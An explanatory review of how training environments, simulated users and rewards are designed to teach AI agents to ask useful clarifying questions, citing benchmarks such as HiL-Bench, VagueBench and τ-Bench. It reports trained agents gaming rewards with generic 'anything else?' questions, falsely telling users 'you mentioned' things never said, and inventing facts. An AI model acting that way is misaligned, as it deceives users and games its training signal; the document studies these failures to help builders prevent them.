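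For the planning problems, which involve stacking blocks, a search program finds the shortest plan from every starting position that fits the known facts. If the same plan is shortest in all of them, the correct response is that no question is needed, even though part of the starting position is unknown. If there are two different shortest plans, the program identifies the facts that would decide between them.

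The guarantee means that one more fact is enough, but often any one of several facts would do, so an agent may have more than one correct question. The guarantee also depends on translating the problem correctly. For the school mathematics problems, people wrote the equations, and Li and colleagues discarded problems that the annotators found ambiguous and equations that didn't give the right answer.

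More importantly for training, an answer that can't be deduced may still be easy to guess. The question of whether Alice is stubborn has only two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time. In a task that rewards only the final answer, asking would raise the success rate by at most 50 percentage points. The answer to the egg problem is much harder to guess because x₀ could be any number. A builder who uses such proofs should also choose questions with many possible answers.

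### Which facts change the best plan?

A missing fact may leave the correct answer uncertain without affecting what the agent should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure this with solvers, programs that find the best plan under a set of rules. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent has a request and incomplete records, and the user knows what has changed today.

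Each plan has a loss. It is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan costs more than the best one, up to a maximum of 1. For a hidden fact h, the solver computes the regret, the worst-case loss of the safest plan available to an agent that doesn't know whether h is true:

regret(h) = min over plans of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

Suppose a van can take a short route that costs 100 or a long one that costs 120, and the hidden fact is that a bridge on the short route is closed.

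| Plan | Loss if the bridge is open | Loss if it is closed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long route | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The long route is the safer choice, so the regret is 0.2. If the bridge were on neither route, the short route would be best either way, so the regret would be 0 and asking would be pointless.

Regret is a better test than the change in cost or profit. In a task about blending candy, the best possible profit is $2,800 at today's prices. With an outdated price for glucose syrup, it appears to be $3,250, but the best blend is the same, so that price has zero regret once the agent knows the other facts. The outdated maltose price changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

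The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles that drive people door to door, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, though the records give 11:40. The regret of this fact is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141 when the agent knows the other facts. Tang and colleagues therefore compute both figures and treat a fact as relevant if either is above zero. Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 affect the decision when the agent knows all the others. Another 95 are look-alikes with zero regret, which test whether an agent asks about the relevant facts.

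Several plans may be equally good according to the records, so showing that one of them fails today doesn't prove that asking is necessary. If nine of ten equally short routes use the closed bridge, an agent that happens to choose the tenth doesn't need to ask. To account for such ties, Tang and colleagues use a solver bound to check whether any plan that is optimal under incomplete knowledge remains optimal today. For the two largest tasks, the solver couldn't prove which plan was best, so the regret is known only as a range.

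Regret measures only the worst case, but training rewards an agent for its average performance. If the bridge is closed on 1% of days, the short route has an average loss of 0.01, so asking can raise the average reward by at most 0.01, even though the regret is 0.2. If the bridge is closed in every training task, the agent can learn to take the long route without asking. A builder therefore has to make the fact true in some tasks and false in others, with neither case rare.

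A builder who uses solvers still needs the sufficiency test, because a fact can matter in a problem the agent can't solve. With every hidden fact supplied, the off-the-shelf models GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had average losses of 0.03 and 0.26. On the 17 tasks in the second-largest group, DeepSeek's loss was 0.59 even with all the facts. DeepSeek would get little reward for asking well on some of those tasks.

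### How necessity erodes

Withheld facts often remain somewhere in the agent's environment. LHAW edits only the prompt, so a detail deleted there may still be in a folder. For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues compared the request and the tools' names, descriptions, outputs and error messages in the full and incomplete versions of each task. They also kept their notes on the changes outside the agent's workspace. A task that needed a question when the builder tested it may stop needing one if the agent gains a new tool. With web search, for example, the agent may find the original software issue online.

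Memorised source tasks cause a similar problem, because a model that has memorised the original fix may be able to supply the missing value without asking. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-Bench Verified because leading models had memorised many of its problems. Ambig-SWE and CLARITI's evaluation set are both built from it, so they share this risk. A builder can test for memorisation by changing the withheld value and updating the grader to match. An agent that still produces the old value without asking has probably memorised it.

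An agent can also learn a default from the training set. If the hidden sort order is newest first in 80% of tasks, an agent that always sorts that way will usually be right without asking. The builder has to vary the answers and check that no single answer succeeds too often.

Better models need fewer questions, so a builder can compare a model's pass rate with the rate its questions would explain. With the question tool, GPT-5.4 passed 1% of HiL-Bench's software tasks and the newer GPT-5.5 passed 32%. GPT-5.4's questions resolved 27% of the blockers, and GPT-5.5's resolved 55%. Each task has about 3.55 blockers. If GPT-5.5 resolved each one independently, it would clear them all in 0.55³·⁵⁵, or 12%, of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 32% of the time. Better questions are therefore enough to explain its higher score, without any guessing. If a model passed far more often than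 its questions could explain, the builder should suspect that the tasks no longer require asking.

Whether asking is necessary also depends on the grader. When Huang and colleagues removed the rules on permitted actions, agents finished about as many tasks as before but broke the rules in every task they finished. If a grader checked only completion, breaking those rules would not affect the reward, so the agent would have no reason to ask about them.

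The builder needs to retest a training set after changing the starting model, the harness, the tools, the files or the grader, and also during training, because the agent improves at the tasks and learns the builder's habits. Early on, the training logs can serve as the test. They contain many rollouts in which the agent didn't ask, and any success among them is evidence that asking wasn't necessary. Once the agent asks almost every time, the logs no longer contain this evidence, so the builder has to turn off the question tool on a sample of tasks at regular intervals. With 100 tasks and three attempts each, the builder could measure a true pass rate of 5% to within roughly 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a rise to 15%.

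## How does the simulated user reveal the withheld information?

Even when an agent can't complete a task without the user, it may learn little about asking good questions. If the simulated user reveals everything in reply to any question, the agent has no reason to choose its questions carefully. If the user responds only to one exact wording, the agent learns that wording rather than how to work out what to ask. The disclosure rule determines where a simulated user falls between these extremes, and the designs tried so far have ranged from a fixed list of answers to an open conversation.

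### A stored answer or a rejection

HiL-Bench has the strictest rule for what the simulated user can reveal. For each blocker, it stores a description, the exact answer and sample questions that ask for that answer in different ways. When the agent asks a question, a frozen Llama 3.3 70B judge compares it with these descriptions and samples. If the question targets a blocker, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". The judge writes nothing of its own, so it can't hint at another answer or make one up.

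Trinh and colleagues have the judge reject questions that are too broad, such as a general request for implementation details when only one parameter is missing. A question about two blockers gets an answer to just one. Under this rule, the judge rejected many questions from off-the-shelf models, counting between 17% and 69% as relevant, depending on the model and the type of task.

Some of the rejections were probably mistakes. When Trinh and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human labels, they found that it accepted 91% of the relevant questions, and that 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant. If these errors are independent, an agent that asks one relevant question about each of four blockers, and doesn't rephrase any that are rejected, gets all four answers in about 69% of attempts (0.91⁴). Trinh and colleagues consider rejecting a relevant question more harmful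 than accepting an irrelevant one. Where the judge recognised fewer than 80% of a task's relevant questions, they added sample questions until it recognised more than 85%. In training, a wrongful rejection either discourages the agent from asking a useful question or teaches it to reword the question until the judge accepts it.

### Only what the agent asked about

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated user speak more naturally but still controls each fact separately. Its dataset, VagueBench, starts with 4,930 complete requests that people made to a commercial AI assistant, averaging 1.4 goals and 4.6 details each. A language model then makes the goal less specific, and in the vaguest versions it also removes details. One of these is "Palo Alto Japanese food". The person wants restaurant recommendations near University Avenue for a business meal at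 around $120 per person, preferably in a private room.

Another language model, GLM-5.1, plays the user. Its prompt lists each hidden item with some trigger keywords and a short reply. For the budget, the keywords are "budget", "price" and "spending". The model follows five rules:

- Reveal an item when the question matches it in meaning, even if none of the keywords appear.
- Deflect if nothing matches, with a reply such as "I haven't decided yet" or "you decide for me".
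- Never volunteer an item.
- Reveal each item only once, and treat a repeated question as already answered.
- Reveal every matching item if one question covers several.

The last rule differs from HiL-Bench's. An agent that asks "which city and what occasion?" gets both answers in VagueBench but would get only one from HiL-Bench's judge. VagueBench therefore rewards an agent for combining questions, which probably suits real users better. Training raised Qwen3.5-27B's ask rate on the vaguest requests from 2% to 91%, but the trained model still obtained only 0.87 hidden items per question, so it mostly asked for one thing at a time.

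Deflections such as "You decide for me" sound natural, but they can mislead an agent by giving it permission to choose. If the model playing the user fails to recognise a good question about the private room and deflects, the agent is told that the user doesn't care, and then loses marks for leaving the private room out. HiL-Bench's "irrelevant question" sounds like an error message, but the agent can't mistake it for a preference.

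### Answering from the whole request

A freer design gives the simulated user the complete request and lets it decide what to reveal. Deng and colleagues trained their question-asking model on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose standard user works this way. The prompt tells the user to reveal information gradually, speak naturally, invent nothing, and say it doesn't remember if the agent asks for a detail that isn't in the request. No rule specifies which question reveals which fact. The users in UserVille and ColBench also have the whole answer, as a precise request or finished code.

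In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), the simulated user has less to reveal. A language model writes a vague request and stores two to four keywords that it left out. The simulated user then works the relevant keywords into its replies, and is instructed not to reveal them all at once. In one example, the user asks when an upcoming "big game" is without naming the sport or the teams, and the hidden keywords are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October.

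These instructions don't withhold the information very well. When an off-the-shelf agent, Gemma 4, asked which sport or game the user meant, the simulated user's reply contained all four keywords. GPT-4o-mini asked nothing and gave the date of the wrong game, and the user's correction also contained all four keywords. ToolTurns is only a test, so no agent learned from these replies. In training, a simulated user that corrected wrong answers this way would encourage guessing, because the agent would get the same facts from a wrong answer as from a good question.

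### Users with no preference or no patience

Users often have no opinion about what an agent asks. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent can find out what kind of explanation a person wants. Each problem has 20–30 possible preferences, such as humour, formal definitions or worked examples, and a typical user cares about only two to four of them. The main simulated user is passive. It answers briefly, volunteers nothing, and replies "I don't have a strong preference about that" when the agent asks about something it doesn't care about.

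This reply is always meant to be true, unlike VagueBench's deflections, but it's also very common. If a user cares about 3 of 25 things, an agent that asks about five at random will miss all three about half the time. Bose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO against this user and rewarded it only for how well the final response suited the person. In one set of conversations, the trained model asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, and four of every five questions got the "no strong preference" reply. On three of the four test sets, its responses suited users less well than responses based on the average user's preferences, which required no questions. Strict answers therefore aren't enough to make an agent adapt its questions to the person.

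A simulated user can also abandon a request early, as in ToolTurns, which limits each request to ten messages. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each message that asks for information. An agent that needs four facts and asks for them one at a time keeps the user until the end in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of conversations. If it asks for all four in one message, it keeps the user in 90%. The risk of losing the user therefore encourages the agent to combine its questions, but only if the disclosure rule lets the user reveal several facts in one reply.

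### One vague question and one specific question

The differences between the simulated users are easiest to see when each gets the same two questions about the Palo Alto restaurant. Only VagueBench's rules were written for this request, so the other replies are inferred from each builder's instructions. Deng and colleagues wrote the strict version of the τ-Bench user for training.

| Simulated user | "Is there anything else I should know?" | "How much do you want to spend per person?" |
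|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | "irrelevant question" | The stored answer, around $120 |
| VagueBench | A deflection, such as "you decide for me" | "around $120 per person" |
| τ-Bench, strict | "No, that's all" | The budget, in the user's own words |
| Passive user | A brief reply, probably with no new detail | The budget, or "no strong preference" if the user has none |
| τ-Bench, standard | The next detail, such as the private room | The budget, in the user's own words |
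| ToolTurns | Possibly every remaining detail | The budget, perhaps with other details |

All six simulated users answer the specific question, so a builder who tests only sensible questions won't see much difference between them. They respond differently to the vague question, and agents in training ask a great many vague questions.

### The generic-question exploit

Deng and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with τ-Bench's standard user. That user is cooperative, so when the agent asked whether there was any additional information, it revealed the next part of its hidden request. Training soon produced a model that asked this kind of question repeatedly. The model earned high rewards but didn't learn to ask about particular details, which it needed to do for more complex tasks.

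A small example shows why training favours such questions. Suppose each revealed fact earns a reward of 1, and the agent tries eight questions at the same point in a conversation. Four are generic, and the cooperative user reveals a fact in reply to each. The other four are specific, but only two ask about something the user hasn't yet revealed. The table shows each question's reward minus the group average, which is 0.75 with the cooperative user and 0.25 with a strict user who reveals nothing in reply to a generic question.

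| Question | Cooperative user | Strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Specific, about a hidden fact | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Specific, about something else | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average of the four specific questions | −0.25 | +0.25 |

With the cooperative user, specific questions score below average as a group because they sometimes fail to get the withheld information, while generic questions always get it. Training then makes specific questions rarer, even though half of them worked. With the strict user, specific questions score above average, and training makes them more common.

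Deng and colleagues' remedy was to train with a strict simulated user and go back to the standard one for testing. Under the strict prompt, the user answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the agent to be more specific. If the agent copies the placeholder text from its own instructions instead of asking a question, the user replies, "Who are you talking to?" This rule suggests that the model had made that mistake during development.

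After training with the strict user, Qwen3-1.7B asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2, and the agent it assisted completed 17.8% of the tasks, up from 14.9%. The agent completed 15.4% when nobody asked clarifying questions. These results come from tests with the cooperative user, so what the model learned from the strict user carried over to a freer one. But Deng and colleagues give no figures for the exploit and no test results for a model trained with the standard user, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the strict user.

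The strict prompt still lets the user answer a vague question if the information is directly relevant to the current step of the request. Whether a vague question works therefore depends on the judgment of the language model playing the user, and an agent in training may find cases where that judgment is lenient.

An outcome-based reward wouldn't prevent this exploit. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generate 20,000 tasks in which the agent has to bring a database into an exact final state. They prefer this check to a language-model judge because an agent can learn to produce a convincing conversation without completing the task. The check guards well against that, but an agent that asks "anything else?" four times gets real facts from a cooperative user, completes the task and passes. To make those questions fail, the designer has to change what the user reveals.

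### Questions about things the user never said

A cooperative user can also fail to correct the agent. In a variant of their experiment, Bose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a user who added a sentence or two of explanation to each answer. The trained model began to claim the user had told it things the user never said.

In one conversation, the simulated user was an instrument maker from Kraków who needed a psychiatric diagnosis explained. He wanted the symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and wanted to go through the material at his own pace. All five of the agent's questions began with "You mentioned" or "You also mentioned", followed by something he had never said. In one, the agent claimed he had mentioned being familiar with diagnostic processes. He replied that he had a basic understanding but no medical training, and didn't point out that he had never mentioned any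 familiarity. Four of his five replies contained nothing useful, and the agent never asked about either of his preferences.

It's not clear why training favoured this opening. The simulated user may have been more likely to elaborate on a claim than to answer a plain question, but Bose and colleagues don't compare the two. They describe the pattern as systematic and argue that the simulated user hid the problem by going along with the claim. They used the passive user instead for their main experiments.

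Strict disclosure rules don't necessarily catch this failure. HiL-Bench's judge only checks what a question is about. Suppose an agent asked "You mentioned a timeout, what was the value?" when the user had never mentioned one. If the timeout was a blocker, the judge would probably return the stored answer, because its rules don't cover what was said earlier. VagueBench's simulated user matches questions to hidden items in much the same way. The false claim wouldn't change the agent's reward, so training wouldn't discourage it.

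An agent's false claim about what the user said matters more than an awkward phrase would, because a person who hears "you mentioned you're happy to share the file" may assume they did say so and agree. A builder could instruct the simulated user to check any claim about the conversation against the transcript, reply "I never said that" if it's false, and reveal nothing until the agent asks properly. This is one of the easier rules to enforce because the transcript is short and available.

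### Facts the user shouldn't know

Knowledge leakage occurs when a simulated user reveals something that the person it represents wouldn't know. The agent then learns to ask the user for information it should have looked up, or for answers that no real user could give.

The most direct reason a simulated user reveals too much is that it was given too much information. An agent could question ColBench's user about each unusual case and reconstruct the finished code from the replies, and some of the hidden details in CLARITI's data came from the eventual fix. A user limited to a fixed list of answers, as in HiL-Bench, can't reveal anything beyond the list, but someone still has to check that a real user would know those answers.

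Gholami and colleagues show their simulated user only the messages it exchanges with the agent, not the agent's tool calls or their results, so it can't repeat a search result that the agent hasn't reported. But the prompt used to generate the user's follow-up requests includes a description of the available tools, which a real user wouldn't have. When people reviewed the simulated messages, one recurring fault was a reference to a tool or value that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

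A simulated user can also invent the answer. After GPT-4o-mini failed to find the date of the Lakers' first home game, the user said it had checked the team's website and the game was on October 28th against the Sacramento Kings. None of this came from the conversation or the hidden keywords. The user's instructions forbid it from attributing made-up facts to the agent, but not from making up facts itself. The agent still failed the request because it never supplied the date itself, but the rest of the conversation was about the invented game. In training, a grader that accepted the user's date would reward the agent for giving up and waiting for the user to supply the answer.

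One disadvantage of hiding the tool results is that a builder can't rely on the simulated user to catch an agent's false statements and has to check them separately. For example, GPT-OSS invented three dates for Lakers games, and the simulated user, who couldn't see that the searches had found no such dates, asked follow-up questions about one of them. This is realistic, since a real person might also have believed the agent.

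### Checking the simulated user

Gholami and colleagues ran the most detailed audit. Their simulated user, Qwen3-32B, writes each message, checks it for eleven kinds of fault, such as repetition, made-up facts and ignoring what the agent said, and rewrites it if necessary. Out of 1,272 messages, it flagged 543 and rewrote 536. A separate rule-based program found 335 defects in the originals of those 536 messages and 197 in the rewrites, a reduction of 41%.

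Human reviewers compared 120 of the pairs without knowing which version was which, and preferred the rewritten message in 63% of them. The benefit depended on the fault:

| Fault that the checker reported | Reviewers preferred the rewritten message |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what the agent said | 26 of 34 |
| Repetition | 13 of 17 |
| Not moving the task forward | 34 of 45 |
| Reused phrasing, with no other fault | 27 of 47 |
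| Too many words | 5 of 19 |

The last row shows that shortening a wordy reply made it worse in most cases, perhaps because the rewrite removed information. If the rewrite removed the fact the agent had asked for, training with such a user would fail to reward a good question.

Overall quality scores are much less useful. A language-model judge gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B almost the same score as simulated users, 0.858 and 0.862 out of 1, before any rewriting. But 43% of GPT-4o-mini's messages contained no specific name or identifier, compared with 19% of Qwen3-32B's. Gholami and colleagues conclude that such judges favour vague users, who never commit to anything they could get wrong. The judge also scored simulated users higher than users in a set of human-written conversations, about 0.85 compared with 0.74. The human-written conversations were shorter and used a different assistant,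 so the comparison isn't exact, but a high score doesn't establish that a simulated user behaves like a person.

In Zhang and colleagues' check of VagueBench, two people and a language model marked which hidden items each of 50 simulated replies revealed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people agreed with each other at 0.84, and the model agreed with them at 0.80 and 0.79. The program that counts revealed items is therefore about as reliable as a human reader. The annotators judged only what each reply contained, so the check doesn't establish whether the question warranted revealing those items.

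Reply length can also distort the training signal. Some methods reward a question according to how much the user's reply changes a model's predictions, and a long reply gives the model more to react to. When Deng and colleagues' agent asked a shopper for a payment method, the shopper gave it and also described the old and new shoes again. Part of the reward may have come from that description. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn by how much the reply changes the agent's next action, and reports that high scores are concentrated on turns that matter to the task. To rule out the effect of length, a builder can compare targeted and generic questions whose replies are equally long. If the targeted questions still score higher, the reward depends at least partly on the reply's content.

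The disclosure rule needs a more direct test. For each task, a builder could send the simulated user four prepared questions: a generic one, a specific one about a hidden fact, a repeat of that specific question, and one that claims the user said something they didn't. The user should fully answer only the second question. The share of generic questions that reveal a fact is the most important result, because it shows how much the agent could gain by asking generic questions instead of specific ones. Testing 200 tasks would require 800 short replies and measure that share to within about 7 percentage points. Repeating the test with questions from the agent's own rollouts would also be sensible, since training may lead the agent to a phrasing the builder didn't think of.

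### Strict rules and free conversation

Strict rules make training harder to exploit, but they can reward an agent for phrasing questions the way the judge prefers. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on HiL-Bench tasks and based the reward on whether its questions addressed a blocker. On new tasks, the quality of its questions and its pass rate improved. But the same kind of judge decided which questions got answers in training and in testing, and the agent can't pass without those answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to phrase questions so that this judge accepts them. A test with a different judge, or with people reading the questions, would measure how much.

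Strict users also give answers that a cooperative person is unlikely to give, such as "No, that's all" when they want a private room and a waiter asks if there's anything else. An agent trained only with strict users may learn never to ask that question, although it's quick and useful at the end of a conversation. Free users do answer it, but then the agent can rely on it for everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even their rule-bound user is more cooperative than real people, who give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

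Builders also choose how much the simulated user's replies vary, partly through the language model's temperature setting, which controls how random its wording is. VagueBench's user runs at 0.1, so the same question gets nearly the same reply each time, while ToolTurns' user answers questions at 0.8. Consistent replies make rewards less noisy and training easier. They also let the agent adapt to one user's habits, so a rising training reward may partly reflect familiarity with that user. To check for this, a builder has to test the agent with a simulated user it wasn't trained with. Kong and colleagues did this by replacing the user after training, and report that their agents handled the change well.

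Zhang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by training the agent on recorded conversations. A stronger language model, which can see the hidden items, suggests several questions at each point, and the simulated user answers them all before training starts. The agent learns which questions were most useful. Because it never talks to the simulated user during training, it can't discover an exploit by trial and error, but it also can't learn any question that the stronger model didn't suggest.

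For training with live conversations, the best option is probably to separate the decision about what to reveal from the wording of the reply. A strict judge can decide which facts the agent's question justifies revealing, and a second model that sees only those facts and the conversation can write the answer in the voice of a hurried, chatty or undecided user. The second model can't leak a fact it doesn't have, but it could still invent one, so its replies need checking. The builder can then vary the user's manner widely without rewarding generic questions. The judge could also allow one "anything else?" per conversation to reveal a single remaining detail, so that the agent learns to ask it at the end and not as a substitute for other questions.

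## Which rewards teach an agent to ask useful questions?

The simplest reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing it. If the agent can't complete the task without the user, this reward already makes asking worthwhile. In UserVille, training with the task reward alone raised the agent's score on vague software requests as much as training that also rewarded good questions. But an agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, and a good question earns no credit if a later mistake makes the agent fail the task. Most other rewards are meant to fix one of these two problems.

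### Learning from success alone

GRPO, as explained earlier, favours rollouts that score above their group's average. Most versions also divide each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With the formula that Qian and colleagues use, five attempts at one underspecified task give these advantages:

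| Five rollouts | Average | Standard deviation | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guess and fail | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| One asks and succeeds, four guess and fail | 0.2 | 0.4 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Four ask and succeed, one guesses and fails | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.5 | −2 |
| All ask and succeed | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A single success has a large effect, but successes may be rare if the agent seldom asks questions. If it asks in 2% of rollouts, only about 10% of groups of five rollouts (1 − 0.98⁵) contain a question. If 40% of the rollouts with a question succeed and guesses always fail, only about 4% of groups contain a success, and the agent learns nothing from the other 96%.

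Kong and colleagues measured how often all the rollouts in a group earned the same reward, using two small off-the-shelf models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Early in training, this happened in 31–42% of groups on ColBench and the UserRL environments, and in 76–81% of groups on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test with much longer conversations.

GRPO also applies one advantage to every word the agent wrote in a rollout. If the agent asks the right question and then writes faulty code, the question gets the same −0.5 as the code, while a pointless question in a successful rollout gets +2. These errors average out over many rollouts, but that takes a lot of compute because each rollout requires a whole conversation with a simulated user.

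### Warm starts

If a model rarely asks questions, builders can get it to ask more by fine-tuning it on example conversations before reinforcement learning, a step called a supervised warm start. Qian and colleagues used about 1,000 conversations from each of five training environments, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the user. Their Qwen3 models then kept improving during reinforcement learning. Without the warm start, the same models levelled off early at lower scores, and Qian and colleagues conclude that this step is critical.

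But a warm start doesn't guarantee that the model will ask anything. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present a training method called CIGAsk and test it mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. Its answers improved, but it asked no questions on PACIFIC, even when the request was ambiguous. After reinforcement learning, it asked a question on about 87% of ambiguous requests.

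For this to happen, the warm-started model must have sometimes asked questions during training. The likely explanation is that Li and colleagues tested it using its most probable output but sampled more randomly in training. A model with a 5% chance of asking would never ask in such a test, yet 23% of its groups of five sampled responses would contain at least one question. A builder should therefore measure the ask rate under the same sampling settings as in training.

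Whether a model needs a warm start depends on what it already does. Kong and colleagues trained without one and still got large improvements. Deng and colleagues also skipped it, but their model already asked too many questions, so it mainly had to learn to ask fewer.

Examples also seem to teach a model how to phrase a question better than they teach it what to ask. After its warm start, the CLARITI model trained by Vijayvargiya and colleagues often asked about details already in the issue, or used the same generic question for different issues. A coding agent fixed 24.2% of issues when the warm-started model asked questions, compared with 22.4% with no questions.

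### Rewarding what the answer reveals

An information-gain reward gives each question its own score as soon as the user replies. Deng and colleagues measure how much the exchange raises the probability of the user's true goal:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

Here L is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in a written description of the goal. A program feeds the model the true description and records the probability the model gives each token, so the model doesn't have to write the description.

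In the shoe exchange mentioned earlier, the shopper, Olivia Lopez, wants gray leather sneakers instead of black ones and plans to use a gift card. Before the model asks anything, the average log-probability per token of her goal is −3.2649. When the model asks how she wants to pay, she names the gift card, and the average rises to −2.6153. The reward is the difference, about +0.65, which corresponds to the typical probability of each token rising from 3.8% to 7.3%. When the model instead asks her to confirm that she still wants the exchange, the average falls slightly, to −3.3193, for a reward of −0.05. Not asking earns 0, so the needless question scores lower than not asking, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for questions.

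By Bayes' rule, the gain before dividing by L is the logarithm of P(answer | goal) / P(answer). The gain is large when a user with this goal is much more likely to give the answer than users in general. If the answer "legal" raises the probability of the right team from 0.25 to 1, the gain is log 4, about 1.39.

The value of information counts only facts that could change the agent's decision, but Deng and colleagues' reward counts anything in the goal description. They had a language model remove personality traits such as "shy" from the descriptions, but zip codes and order details remained. A question that gets the user to state a zip code can therefore earn a reward even if the agent doesn't need it. The generic-question exploit described earlier also works on this reward.

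Deng and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on 2,676 decision points from 500 retail conversations. They tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent that used the answers was off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B throughout.

| Who asks the questions | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
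| Qwen3-1.7B, off the shelf | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language-model judge's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the user states the full goal at the start | 20% | 16% | 18% | 0 |

Success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%, and better questions could hardly have added more, because the agent completed only 18% of tasks even with the full goal. The gain is about two extra retail tasks and one or two airline tasks per run, which could easily be chance. The better evidence is that the same trained model raised success in both domains for all five agents it was paired with, from an average of 23.6% to 27.3%.

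The poor result from rewarding the goal's probability after the answer is puzzling. All the questions in a group follow the same conversation, so they share the same starting probability, and subtracting the group average removes it anyway. The two rewards should therefore train the model in the same way, unless the training program treated deciding not to ask differently from asking. Some of the 5-point gap between them may be noise.

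### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

CIGAsk's information gain is based on the correct answer to the user's question and not on a description of the goal:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

Both versions include the agent's question, so the difference comes only from the user's reply. In one example, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and correctly answers 73,260. An off-the-shelf model asks for "more context", but the user only repeats the request, and the model answers 131,028. If the reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 30% to 90%, the gain is log 3, or 1.10. Li and colleagues multiply this gain by 0.3, so the question's reward would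 be 0.33. They apply the reward at the question, so a later mistake doesn't cancel it.

A question has to occur before it can earn anything, so Li and colleagues add a bonus for choosing correctly whether to ask:

| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same prompt, so the bonus's effect depends on the difference between asking and not asking, which is 0.6 for ambiguous requests and 0.3 for clear ones. The bonus therefore encourages necessary questions more strongly than it discourages needless ones. It has no effect if none of the rollouts in a group asks, because they all lose the same 0.3.

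The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 PACIFIC questions. Answer F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Version | Answer F1 | Ask rate | False-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf, free to ask or answer | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Warm start only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on answer quality | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
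| The same, plus the bonus but not information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk-7B, with all three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in both necessary and unnecessary questions. Rewarding information gain seems to improve the questions, since it raises F1 by about 5 points with or without the bonus. But Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and the results are sensitive to small changes. Increasing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered F1 to 0.703, a bigger drop than removing the information gain reward caused. The effect of information gain is therefore less certain than the change in ask rate, which is too large to be chance.

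Rewards of this kind also need a simulated user that answers correctly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in that role, F1 was 0.783 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.677 with a 3-billion-parameter model. In a manual check of eight cases, the smaller model's reply matched the user's real meaning only once. If the agent asks which period the user means and the simulated user gives the wrong one, a good question earns little or even loses points.

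### Should the scoring model stay frozen?

Li and colleagues calculate the gain with a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. Deng and colleagues use the current version of the model they are training, so the same exchange can earn different rewards at different points in training. Suppose the model has trained on a task several times and memorized the answer. The user's reply might then raise the answer's probability only from 85% to 90%, for a gain of 0.06 instead of 1.10. The reward for asking nearly disappears, although the model would still need to ask on a new task.

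In CIGAsk, replacing the frozen scorer with the current model reduced F1 from 0.795 to 0.607 and the ask rate from 87% to 23%. That is worse than using no information gain at all, so the changing scorer apparently did harm, though this too was a single run. Deng and colleagues saw no such collapse, and their average reward rose steadily. They argue that the score should reflect what the model itself is uncertain about. A frozen scorer may keep rewarding facts that a more capable agent could now infer, but it is still the safer default because the agent can't change its own scoring.

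### Rewarding a change in the next action

Kong and colleagues' method, InfoPO, needs neither the goal nor the correct answer to score a question. It measures how much the reply changes what the agent does next:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(next action | conversation, reply) − log P(next action | conversation, "No information found")]

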